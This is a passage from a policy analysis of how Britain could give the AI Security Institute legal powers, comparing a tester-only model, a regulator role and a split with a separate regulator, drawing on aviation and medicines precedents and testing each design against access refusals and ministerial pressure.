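If AISI also had the power to delay a release, the people who found a danger could act on it the same day. No other British body has comparable experience of breaking frontier models' safeguards. A new regulator would have to hire from the same small group of specialists, so Britain might end up with two weak teams.

Many people who work with AISI would object that companies share less with a body that can punish them. A developer that volunteers an embarrassing near miss now gets free help. If AISI could fine the developer, the same report would be evidence against it, and its lawyers would want to read everything before it was shared.

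American aviation shows that this fear is justified, but that anonymity and leniency together can overcome much of it. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised leniency to pilots and controllers who reported their own mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing names before passing on the lessons. The FAA still waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the person files a report within ten days.

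NASA's scheme is for individuals, though, and an AI company can't easily be anonymous when only a handful build frontier models. Medicines may be a better comparison for company data. Drug companies give enormous amounts of trial data to a regulator, even though it can ruin them, because they can't sell the drug otherwise. The worst arrangement would be a body that can punish companies for what they disclose but can't require disclosure. An AI regulator would need strong powers to demand information, and would need to penalise companies more for hiding a problem than for having one.

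If AISI had legal powers, its scientists would spend more time writing evidence that could survive an appeal, and some would leave for jobs where they could do research. Lawyers would also have to review the findings, a serious delay for an institute that sometimes gets four days with a model.

### Keeping AISI as tester beside a separate regulator

Parliament could instead divide the work between AISI and a regulator. AISI would test models and report serious dangers to the regulator, which would weigh them against a model's benefits and decide whether to restrict it. The regulator could also disagree with AISI, which is useful because testers whose job is to look for dangers may overestimate the ones they find.

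This helps keep companies candid, as NASA's scheme does. The Act could let AISI keep its working notes and early conversations private, and require it to pass on only findings above a set level of danger. That wouldn't fully reassure companies, because AISI would have to pass on the findings they fear most. But they could ask AISI for help with an ordinary fault without starting an investigation.

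Delay is a stronger objection. The government first set out its plans for online safety regulation in April 2019, and Ofcom could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025. AI developers might release a dozen generations of models in that much time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, and describes a debate about whether to create it soon or in a later bill. Ministers could hold powers in the meantime.

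Interim powers for ministers would avoid the delay, but the decision to stop a model would then be made by a politician who may be negotiating an investment with its developer. Parliament could set an expiry date for the powers and require ministers to publish AISI's advice whenever they used them or decided against using them. Giving the job to Ofcom would be quicker than creating a new body, although Ofcom would still need to hire people who understood AISI's results.

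### Three events that would test the designs

The table applies each design to a company that refuses access, a foreign government that blocks it, and a minister who narrows AISI's remit.

| Design | Company refuses | Foreign government blocks | Minister narrows the remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI as now | AISI goes without, and ministers can complain | Ministers have to lobby | Takes effect by announcement |
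| AISI with a statute and right of access | AISI asks a court to order access | Ministers have to lobby, but the company must explain its breach | Needs a new Act, if the law lists the subjects |
| AISI as regulator | AISI fines the company or bars the model from Britain | The same, with a larger British penalty | Needs a new Act, but ministers may still choose its head |
| AISI beside a regulator | The regulator fines the company or bars the model | The same, with a larger British penalty | Needs a new Act, and the regulator can ask other testers for evidence |

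If a company refuses access, all three designs that need an Act would improve on the present position. But a right of access is only as effective as the penalty for refusing it, and a court order can take longer than the time left before launch. A ban on offering an untested model in Britain would help, because the delay would then cost the developer money.

**A foreign government blocks access.** None of the designs would have reliably prevented the interruption in autumn 2026, and stronger powers could make a dispute with the US government worse. If a regulator barred an American model because the US government had forbidden its developer to share it, British hospitals and businesses would lose the model over a decision that neither they nor the developer had made. Reynolds's argument is strongest here. Parliament could let the regulator accept American test results for a limited period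 while ministers negotiated, though AISI would then be relying on tests it hadn't run.

If AISI's remit had been set in statute and had included effects on society, the minister Peter Kyle could not have dropped bias from it as easily as he did in February 2025. He would have had to ask Parliament to change the law, or persuade AISI's director to give the subject very little time. He could also have cut AISI's budget and left the director to choose which work to drop. Protecting AISI from this kind of pressure would require funding and appointment arrangements like the National Audit Office's, which governments rarely offer to a body that might embarrass them.

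Legal independence from ministers doesn't protect a body from company influence. ARIA, the research funding agency, has its own Act, and in the summer of 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in her September letter, and asked Narayan whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the chair step out of the room. An Act for AISI would need its own rule on outside jobs, covering its leaders while they serve and for some time after they leave.
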